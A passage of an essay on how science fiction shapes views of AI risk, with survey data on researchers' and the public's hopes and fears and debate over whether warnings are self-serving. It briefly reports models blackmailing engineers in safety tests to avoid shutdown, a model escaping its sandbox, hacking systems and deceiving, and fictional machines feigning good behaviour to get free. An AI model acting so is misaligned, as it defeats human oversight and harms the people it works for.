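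Good added that people rarely made this point outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. His argument doesn't depend on science fiction, though, and he published it three years before the film *2001* came out. Scientists also influenced the fiction. In his novel of *2001*, Clarke credits "Minsky and Good" with the neural network breakthrough that made HAL possible. Someone whose fear of AI comes from HAL may have got it indirectly from scientists, much as Reagan got Willis Ware's warning about computer security from *WarGames*.

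Good's opinion of the machine changed. His 1965 paper begins by claiming that human survival depends on building it soon. In autobiographical notes from 1998, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that the word "survival" should be "extinction". His stated reason was that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he didn't mention the film he had worked on.

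Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote novels. According to Dillon, his novella *True Names* (1981) influenced people working on virtual reality. In a 1993 essay, "The Coming Technological Singularity", Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

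Vinge cited Good for the basic argument, but also said that science fiction writers had noticed the problem early. They tried to write specific stories about what technology would do, and increasingly found an "opaque wall" across the future. Writing fiction could plausibly influence beliefs about danger in this way, because an author can't easily write the thoughts of a character far cleverer than any human, and someone who has tried may be quicker to see how hard such a mind would be to predict. This effect would be limited to the very few people who write fiction.

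In the essay, Vinge also considered the ban in Herbert's *Dune* on machines in the likeness of the human mind. He thought such laws would fail because the economic and military advantages of automation are so large that a country with a ban would only ensure that someone else got them first. Good later gave the same reason for his pessimism.

### Musk, Altman and Amodei

In 2014 Elon Musk praised the *Dune* novels on Twitter and said that Herbert advocates limits on machine intelligence. This is a fair summary of the commandment, though it leaves out Herbert's doubts about what the ban achieved. Musk named *Dune* himself, which is better evidence that it mattered to him than a resemblance between his views and Herbert's. But in the same year he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and it is unclear from these posts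 whether *Dune* made him worry or only gave him an example. Any wish for limits did not keep him from co-founding OpenAI in 2015 and founding another AI company, xAI, in 2023.

The film *Her* had a clearer influence on Sam Altman. On 13 May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a natural spoken conversation, he posted the single word "her". Scarlett Johansson, who voices Samantha in the film, then said he had asked her the previous year to voice the system and she had refused. She also thought one of its voices sounded very much like hers. OpenAI withdrew the voice but said it belonged to another actress and was not an imitation.

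Altman's request to Johansson came months before the launch, so the evidence that the film influenced him doesn't depend on his later recollections. The film influenced how the product should sound and feel, but OpenAI would almost certainly have given ChatGPT a voice anyway, since other companies had sold talking assistants for years.

Altman's fear of AI seems to have come from non-fiction. In a blog post of February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. A film gave him something to hope for, whereas the popular explanation would predict that his hopes came from the technology and his fears from films.

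Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written about both the benefits and the risks of AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on the benefits, he tries to avoid science fiction "baggage". He complains that people often discuss radical futures in a "sci-fi" tone, with uploaded minds and space exploration, which makes others take them less seriously. Yet he took the title from a poem by Richard Brautigan, and near the end he discusses *The Player of Games*, one of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. In it, a player from the Culture defeats the emperor of a brutal society at the game on which that society bases its power, which Amodei takes to suggest that the Culture's more humane values are also a winning strategy.

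Amodei's essay on the risks of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. An astronomer says that if she could ask an alien civilisation one question, she would ask how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself.

Amodei isn't necessarily inconsistent in using these stories while criticising a science fiction tone. He objects to a tone that makes serious claims seem unreal, and he uses the stories to illustrate points he also argues for. The *Contact* scene only raises a question, so his argument depends little on it. He relies more on *The Player of Games*, but its hero wins because Banks decided he would, so someone who doubts that humane values tend to win has no reason to be persuaded by the novel.

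In the same essay, Amodei worries that AI models could absorb expectations about their own behaviour from fiction, because companies train them on enormous amounts of text, including many stories in which AIs rebel. If he is right, these stories could affect what AI models do even if they hardly affect what people think of AI.

### How many researchers are ambivalent

Executives and famous scientists are a tiny part of the field, and journalists quote them partly because their views are striking. Surveys give a better idea of what AI researchers in general think. In an early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, when some people still dismissed the subject as science fiction. The respondents expected superintelligence to arrive less than 30 years after machines reached a high level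 of general ability.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading venues. Respondents were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is close to superintelligence. They then divided 100% probability among possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst.

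Of those who answered, 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet 48.4% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Among the pessimists, 58.6% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

These answers show uncertainty, which isn't quite the same as ambivalence. A person can be unsure whether it will rain without having mixed feelings about rain. People who think extinction is a real possibility are presumably troubled by it, but the survey didn't ask how strongly anyone felt. Grace and colleagues also report that 64% gave some probability to both extremes, but that figure is less informative because it includes people who gave 1% to each.

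The exact probabilities deserve little weight. When Grace and colleagues asked one group about the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. When they asked another group about the chance of this happening because people couldn't control advanced AI, the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way this could happen, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The researchers also made at least one poor forecast. They expected AI to take another 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals, and it took far less.

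Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard came closer to measuring ambivalence. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists about the risks and benefits of AI, then used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. They called people who saw high risks and high benefits ambivalent. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) presents their results alongside those of a survey of the public.

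| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

On this measure, AI scientists are about twice as likely as the public to be ambivalent and much more likely to be simply positive. The public's figure falls within the 15% to 35% range that Quinnipiac's separate questions about concern and excitement allowed for Americans. The survey covered AI's social impacts in general, though, so a scientist in the ambivalent group could be thinking of medicine and misinformation rather than superintelligence.

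### Where experts and the public differ

Experts are more ambivalent than the public mainly because they are more hopeful. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) compares survey responses from 5,410 American adults with those from 1,013 U.S.-based people who had written or presented work at AI conferences. Both surveys were from the second half of 2024.

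| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 38% | 38% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Think AI is more likely to benefit than harm them | 76% | 24% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
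| Extremely or very concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |

The two groups chose the middle answer equally often, but Bao and colleagues' results suggest that their reasons may differ. More experts may have chosen it because they see both a lot of good and a lot of harm.

The experts were excited about AI even though they were as concerned as the public about bias and slightly more concerned about inaccurate information. They were much less worried about jobs, perhaps because they expected to gain from AI themselves. Sixty-three percent of the male experts expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of the female experts.

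The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London found similar views. They emailed nearly 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers in summer 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses from 92 countries. When asked to pick harms AI could cause, researchers most often chose the same three as the British public: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. 87% of the researchers thought the benefits at least balanced the risks, including 54% who, according to Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril*, thought the benefits were greater.

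In another comparison, PsyPost reports that experts rated 71 imagined developments, including machines destroying humanity, as more likely on average than the public did, but also as less risky to themselves and more beneficial. Experts and the public have presumably seen many of the same films, so a theory about frightening stories doesn't explain their biggest difference, which is how much good they expect from the technology.

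### How many researchers worry about extinction

When O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people answered in their own words. Only about 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the prominence of extinction in media and policy misrepresents the field.

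This is fair as a statement about priorities, but it doesn't contradict the median of 5% in the survey by Grace and colleagues. A researcher could think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) were counted separately from existential risk (3.4%). Together they total 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, though this is an upper limit because the team could place one answer in up to three categories.

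Some respondents mentioned fiction to reject it. One worried about what people do with AI much less intelligent than HAL or Skynet, not about a rogue superintelligence. Another disliked how people treat AI as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". The first respondent's worry is very close to Mohiam's in *Dune*, though the respondent doesn't mention the novel. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of those asked thought people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. Many researchers apparently think the public worries for the wrong reasons but that some worry is justified.

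All these surveys may misrepresent the field because few people reply. About 15% of those contacted responded to Grace and colleagues, and 7.6% to O'Donovan and colleagues. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of venues, which left out the leading ones for AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation and suspected that busy senior people often do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme example of self-selection, in which the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk answered a question adapted from the Grace survey. Their median estimate before the event was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure.

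### Why people build what they fear

Many AI researchers don't fear what they are building. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of beliefs. In one, future AI is a tool that people can always switch off, and catastrophic risks are overstated. In the other, AI is an agent that will develop drives such as self-preservation. Experts who held the first set of beliefs tended to want artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, while those who held the second tended to be more cautious.

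The least worried participants were also the least familiar with the technical literature on AI safety. Field takes this as a reason to teach the basic ideas of AI safety more widely, but worry could also lead people to read about it. The study is small, with only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship. Its figures for familiarity are also slightly inconsistent. According to the abstract, 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as power. But a table in the paper implies that 37% knew at least a little about it. Even so, participants who knew these arguments tended to worry more. Familiarity with *The Terminator* could hardly explain this difference, because nearly everyone in the field knows the film.

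In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% of respondents thought AGI was inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%), and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They saw more benefits than risks overall, according to Tech Brew (2025). However, the 5% may not be the same people who wanted fast development, and the published figures don't show how many respondents were both worried and eager.

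Some people build what they fear, and their most common explanation is that somebody else would build it anyway. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later made public through their legal dispute, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if one company stopped, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and that if all companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Vinge made much the same argument in 1993, before any of these companies existed, so the companies didn't invent it to excuse themselves.

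The argument for joining the race can fail even if others would go ahead anyway. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company gets there first and 10% if a careful one does. A careful company that enters with an even chance of winning lowers the risk to 15%. But if its entry also makes everyone hurry, and this adds 6 points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 21%, slightly worse than if it had stayed out. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but there is some reason for concern because people worried about the race have repeatedly added competitors to it. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI partly as a counterweight to Google, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk later founded xAI.

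Expected benefits also explain much of why developers accept the risks of AI. Amodei thinks that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Someone who believes that would expect many people to die because of a long delay, and could reasonably accept some risk to avoid one. This is a weaker reason to hurry if slowing down would make extinction less likely, since the cures would still come, only later. AI researchers disagree about speed. When Grace and colleagues asked them which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower than the current pace, 27% the current pace and 38% faster.

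Some people admit to a less respectable motive, curiosity. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told *The New Yorker* that he could give the usual arguments, but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". In 2023 he told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. The word "excuse" suggests that he didn't find it wholly convincing. When Musk's company launched a new model in July 2025, he said AI would probably turn out well, but that even if it didn't, he would like to be alive to see it happen.

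Money and status are harder to assess, because few people would give them as reasons. They surely help explain why researchers join companies that pay extremely well, but they explain the mixture of hope and fear less well, because more than three-quarters of the respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues worked at universities or research organisations. Academics also benefit when their field becomes important, but far less than someone with shares in an AI company. Interests may still affect judgement. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. Working for a company may make people trust companies more, or people who distrust companies may avoid working for them.

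Fiction adds little to these explanations. It may have drawn some people into AI and made a thinking machine seem worth building. But it can't easily explain why some people keep building what they fear while others refuse, because both groups grew up with much the same stories. In the statements from Altman, Amodei, Hinton and Vinge, none of them gives a story as the reason for continuing despite the danger.

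### Whether the warnings are self-serving

Critics suspect that the ambivalence of AI leaders is partly a performance. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity that works on poverty, observes that the people behind the technology have predicted both disaster and unimaginable prosperity. Both predictions make AI seem uniquely powerful and its creators the natural experts on how to restrict or encourage it. Karanam likewise points out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that many of those who warn of doom build these systems every day. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of using fear to lobby for rules that would shut out competitors. LeCun's employer also had an interest in the matter, since Meta gave its own models away and stood to lose from such rules.

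Hinton offered himself as a counterexample. He had left Google that year to talk freely about the danger, which is hard to explain as marketing. Some of the warnings are also older than the interests they supposedly serve. Good had no AI company when he wrote his in 1965, and Altman published his blog post before OpenAI existed, though he was already a prominent investor. Many of the researchers who put the chance of extinction at 5% or more did so in a survey, where their answers brought them no publicity.

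In the surveys, people in industry express less fear of AI than others do, although one might expect them to express more if fear were simply good for business. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Field asked a small sample to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. Industry professionals averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57.

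This is weaker evidence about executives, who deal with governments and investors and have more to gain from seeming both powerful and responsible. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's criticism can also hold even if the executives' warnings are sincere. A warning from the head of an AI company draws attention to how powerful the company's products could become, and it can lead politicians to ask that person what the rules should be, rather than someone without a stake in the answer.

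## What this means for how AI risk is described

A warning about AI can be correct even if the person giving it has something to gain or it sounds like a film. Some people make the mistake of fearing AI because they have watched a machine turn on its makers in a film, and others make the mistake of dismissing a danger because it reminds them of *The Terminator*.

### Why a story isn't evidence

The AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained for more than twenty years about people who argue from films. He named the mistake in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, and explained it in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007). He wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, people responded more than half the time by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

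Part of Yudkowsky's objection is that storytellers need drama. He quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, though this may be much more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots. But Yudkowsky thinks correcting for drama isn't enough. A forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes, while a novelist has to choose one, down to which door a character walks through and which weapon they carry. Every added detail makes the exact story less likely, and a short label such as "*The Matrix*" makes it easy to overlook how many details there are.

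He also argues that most of the work in forecasting comes before anyone asks a yes-or-no question. He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. Suppose a scenario is so specific that its odds start at 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. After 98 bits of evidence the odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and only five more bits bring them to 8 to 1, or 89%. Nearly all the evidence goes into making the scenario worth considering. Someone who opens a discussion by asking whether AIs will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped gathering that evidence.

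Yudkowsky thinks people treat a film as a historical case from somewhere else, which they can recall easily without believing that it happened here. The students in Budapest who named *The Matrix* when asked for a bad future, but thought it exaggerated, fit this description. Yudkowsky caught himself doing it too. When someone cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the performance of a fictional character.

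His psychological claim is weaker than his logical one. He asks how much "havoc" a two-hour film could wreak on someone's judgement, given that glimpsing a single word can affect it. But in the later experiments by Bingaman and colleagues and by Young and Carpenter, pictures of Skynet and the label "killer robots" had no overall effect. These results don't undermine his logical claim, because a film can be worthless as evidence even if it hasn't misled many people.

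The existence of stories about murderous machines shouldn't change someone's estimate of the risk if writers are equally likely to produce them whether or not the danger is real. Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence at 10%, so that the danger is real in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds that match what they know. Such stories sell well, so suppose also that writers produce them in 90% of the dangerous worlds and 90% of the safe ones. The stories then exist in 90 dangerous worlds and 810 safe ones. On learning that they exist, the person should put the chance at 90 out of 900, which is still 10%.

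Stories would count as evidence if writers were more likely to produce them when the danger was real. If they did so in 90% of the dangerous worlds and 80% of the safe ones, the stories would raise a 10% chance of danger to about 11% (90 out of 810). Stories by a novelist who knew the field well and was trying to forecast might deserve more weight. Yudkowsky allows that one may treat Vinge's choices as a clue to Vinge's opinion, but it would be simpler to read Vinge's essay on the subject, where he gives his reasons.

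### Dismissing a danger because it resembles a film

The same calculation applies to people who dismiss a danger as science fiction. The stories should lower the estimate below 10% only if writers are more likely to produce them when the danger is imaginary than when it is real. There is no obvious reason to think they are, and film-makers have also depicted real dangers such as nuclear war and epidemics.

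Learning that a belief came from a film can remove a reason for holding it, but doesn't show that the belief is false. If a friend's warning raised someone's estimate of the risk from 5% to 10%, and the friend turned out to have got it all from *The Terminator*, the estimate should go back to 5%, not to zero. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. I. J. Good's 1965 argument that machines could design better machines is no stronger or weaker because Kubrick and Clarke later used it.

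Refuting a film's scenario also does little to refute the general danger. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance, and a film adds five details, such as time travel or an army of metal skeletons. Suppose also that each detail has an independent 50% chance of being part of the catastrophe, though this is too high for time travel. The film's exact scenario then has a probability of about 0.3%, and proving it impossible would leave the overall risk at about 9.7%.

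Eden (2016), who had spent several years editing work on both sides of the debate, found in *The Singularity Controversy* that critics of AI risk often do argue this way, attacking the plots of films and sometimes attributing those plots to authors who had rejected them. Nearly all the serious accounts he reviewed describe a machine that harms people because its goals take no account of them. These accounts don't require a machine to hate humanity the way Skynet does, so the argument that computers can't hate doesn't refute them.

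People who warn about AI have had trouble escaping comparisons to science fiction. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute said in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". Editors have few other pictures to illustrate superintelligence, but readers who see a Terminator may reasonably conclude that the article isn't serious.

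People use comparisons to religion, as well as to films, for this purpose. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to commentators who wanted to set the subject aside, mentions a *Washington Post* article whose sources thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". Some religions predict the end of the world, but that isn't evidence about computers either. The reply's title summarizes its position that even a fairly small chance of enormous damage deserves attention.

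### What fiction is good for

The best argument for taking fiction seriously is that stories might help people find the possibilities worth considering, which Yudkowsky himself says is the hard part, even if they can't show how likely anything is. Javorsky says that people can't mitigate risks they can't imagine. Eden complains about blockbusters but thinks that some science fiction has contributed greatly to the understanding of AI's behaviour and its risks.

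In *Ex Machina*, for example, the reason for doubting Ava's affection applies to any machine that might behave well in order to get out, and readers can check that argument even though Ava is fictional. The argument would be just as good in a philosophy paper, but fewer people would have encountered it. *Dune* similarly lets readers follow a ban on thinking machines through to some less obvious consequences, such as dependence on drugs and human computers. The novel can't show whether a real ban would have similar effects.

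Science fiction writers favor the possibilities that make good scenes, so a reader who relies on them will know of many machine rebellions and hardly any slow transfers of decisions from people to machines. Yudkowsky's most serious complaint is that people rely on remembered stories instead of imagining anything for themselves. A person could avoid this by reading more widely, or by using a story to find a question and then setting the story aside.

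The Future of Life Institute has tried to broaden the range of stories about AI by paying for new ones. Its worldbuilding competition asked teams to imagine futures with friendly AI, and the entries included a world where an AI distributes goods fairly and one where artificial governance programs argue for peace. The institute has also helped run a contest for television scripts. The new stories may well offer ideas that *The Terminator* doesn't, but the contests favor hopeful stories as strongly as Hollywood favors stories about danger, and a hopeful story is no reason to change a 10% risk estimate either.

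### Whether science fiction distorts policy

Some opponents of AI regulation think films have already done political damage. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that usually opposes restrictions on new technology, made this argument in 2016 in *Policymakers, Don’t Take Your Clues from “Techno-pocalypse” Movies*. It attributes worries about losing control of AI to a "paranoia about evil machines" that popular culture has encouraged for two centuries, and fears that restrictive policies could follow.

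The foundation's one example of a politician using a film is from a 2013 Senate hearing on threats from space, where a senator cited *Armageddon*, in which astronauts try to blow up an asteroid. An expert witness at the hearing corrected the senator, explaining that the film was not a good guide to what the country should do. The foundation doesn't mention any law that resulted.

The foundation doesn't quite follow its own advice about films. It praises *Star Wars* for showing AI as "a useful tool", but that portrayal is no better as evidence than Skynet. It also describes Ava in *Ex Machina* as a "psychotic" robot who deceives people into caring about her, though Alex Garland made the film largely in her defence.

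Legal critics take the argument further, saying that decades of stories about rebellious machines have encouraged audiences to see AI negatively, and that politicians may respond with a pause, a moratorium or a licensing system. They argue that a pause might be hard to lift, because people tend to prefer existing arrangements, and that licensing could slow innovation. They conclude that policymakers should correct for the influence of science fiction before they decide anything.

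The argument that policymakers should correct for the influence of films depends on films changing public opinion and public opinion then changing policy. Neither the American panel nor the experiment with pictures gives much support to the idea that films change public opinion. Decades of films may still have made everyone a little more afraid, but nobody has a good estimate of how much, and anyone who wants policymakers to correct for the distortion needs at least a rough one.

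The second step is also doubtful. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that when the public doesn't treat an issue as a priority, officials and organised interests mostly decide the outcome. In the June 2025 survey it uses, people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. A film could still reach a politician directly, as *WarGames* reached Reagan, but that doesn't depend on public fear.

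People also worry about AI for other reasons. In the same survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Only 33% thought that AI developers had the public's interests and safety in mind. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023 and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. People seem to have reacted more to news about real families than to anything resembling *The Terminator*.

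This reply is a better defense of the public than of any particular warning. Concern about jobs and chatbots isn't evidence that a superintelligence would escape control, and someone might support a moratorium for reasons that have little to do with what it would prevent. The legal critics' practical objections don't depend on whether films influenced the public either. If a pause would be hard to lift, that counts against it even if everyone who voted for it had read only technical papers. The preference for existing arrangements can also make people slow to regulate a technology that is already widely used.

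### The *Dune* frame and the *Ex Machina* frame

A story can affect how people describe a risk without changing how large they think it is. *Dune* and *Ex Machina* frame AI risk differently, and a person who adopts one story's framing will tend to look for certain causes and remedies and miss others.

In the *Dune* frame, the danger is people who use machines to rule other people, and the remedy is to prohibit the machines. This frame draws attention to who owns an AI system and what they want from it, but obscures the possibility that the owner loses control. If Mohiam is right about the past, giving the machines to decent people could keep it from happening again, but a decent owner is little protection against a system that pursues goals nobody intended.

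The frame also makes prohibition look like a single act. By the time *Dune* begins, the ban has lasted for thousands of years and nearly everyone accepts it as scripture, so Herbert does not need to explain who inspects the laboratories or what happens if one planet refuses. Anyone who proposes a real ban has to answer those questions first. The slogan of a Butlerian Jihad also excludes audits, licences and limits on particular uses, which many voters say they would accept.

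In *Ex Machina*, the danger comes from a machine that deceives the person testing it and a maker too reckless to stop. This is useful for thinking about how AI is tested. But because the maker, Nathan, stands in for a whole company, a viewer could conclude that a kinder or more sober maker would have been safe.

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, makes a related complaint about news and politics. He argues that saying an AI system "decided" something diverts attention from the companies and authorities that built it, bought it and set its purpose. He doesn't study fiction, but the complaint fits Ava's story well. Rehak goes too far in saying that AI systems can't manipulate anyone strategically, since models from several companies have blackmailed fictional engineers in safety tests to avoid a shutdown. Even so, people chose how to train those models and whether to release them.

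*Ex Machina* also gives Ava a motive that anyone can understand, so viewers could conclude that a machine turns on people only if they mistreat it. In the accounts Eden describes, a machine can turn on people without being mistreated.

Different science fiction frames can lead people to ask different questions about the same incident. In the summer of 2026, focus group participants heard about an incident from that year in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked other systems and engaged in deception. Someone thinking of *Ex Machina* would ask what the model was trying to do and why its testers didn't notice, while someone thinking of *Dune* would ask who benefits from building such a model and whether anyone should be allowed to. A regulator needs answers to all of these questions, as well as to routine ones that neither story raises,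 such as who configured the sandbox and whom the company had to notify.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics accept that existential risk may be worth studying but think that talking about it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" for this reason.

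*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from the current harms of AI. One step is that such talk increases hype and investment in AI. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the talk. Another step is that hype causes the distraction, but even if hype did increase, it wouldn't necessarily distract people from current harms.

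Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such distraction happens in individual readers. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All participants were American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with opening sentences, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

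The table compares people who read the existential headlines with people who read nothing. The third experiment repeated questions from the other two.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
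| Impact of immediate harm, if it occurred | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't make immediate harm seem less plausible, and may have made it seem slightly more plausible. The only sign of distraction from immediate harm is the −0.42 for impact, which narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests and didn't recur in the third experiment. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

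The experiments are good evidence about what readers think, but participants never had to choose between dangers. A person can rate two dangers highly on a questionnaire, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and research funders have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this distinction and notes that the experiments don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Critics' concerns about ministers and foundations therefore remain untested.

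When Hoes announced the results on social media, she contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepted her finding but called the phrase totally inappropriate. Her wording doesn't affect her data, but it does show how naturally the comparison with fiction comes to mind, even for a researcher whose result counted in favour of the people she was describing.

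### Which warnings people respond to

Nonfiction warnings can change opinions in a single sitting. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou and colleagues had 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks. Afterwards the readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if the articles changed views of AI's effect on society than if they didn't, which is very strong evidence of a change but doesn't show how large it was. It was unclear whether the articles made people more worried about losing control of AI, which is surprising given the subject.

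The same experiment tested whether describing AI as though it were a person changes readers' opinions. Some of the other 718 participants read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do". Others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to nearly all the opinions Hou and colleagues measured. The phrase "killer robots" didn't change answers either. Together, these results suggest that what a warning claims matters more than its vocabulary, at least over one session. Repeated exposure could still have an effect.

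People who know little about the subject change their minds most. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who answered both before and after the Harvard event. Of those with little previous familiarity, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience chose to attend, and one of the two researchers works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about superintelligence. In a pilot study, Wilson had people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, after which 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned. But he asked people to judge how much their own concern had changed, which encourages them to report a change.

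Warnings about extinction do badly, however, when people compare them with other messages. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues studied what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They showed 1,063 American adults sets of four messages drawn at random from 18, and asked which was most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

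These scores are relative, so a message can come last and still persuade. Hoes and Gilardi's participants did respond to headlines about existential risk when they had no alternative to prefer. The message test also didn't require anyone to sign anything. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation, so they had reason to look for messages that mobilise people, but no obvious reason to want the extinction message to come last.

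They explain the result by saying that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and find it hard to care about things unlike anything in their own lives. The message test doesn't show which of these explanations is right, if any. They also have to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, succeeded in mobilising the public, as they say it did. They argue that many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, so the film was less remote from experience than a story about superintelligence. This may be true, but they are explaining the film's success after the fact.

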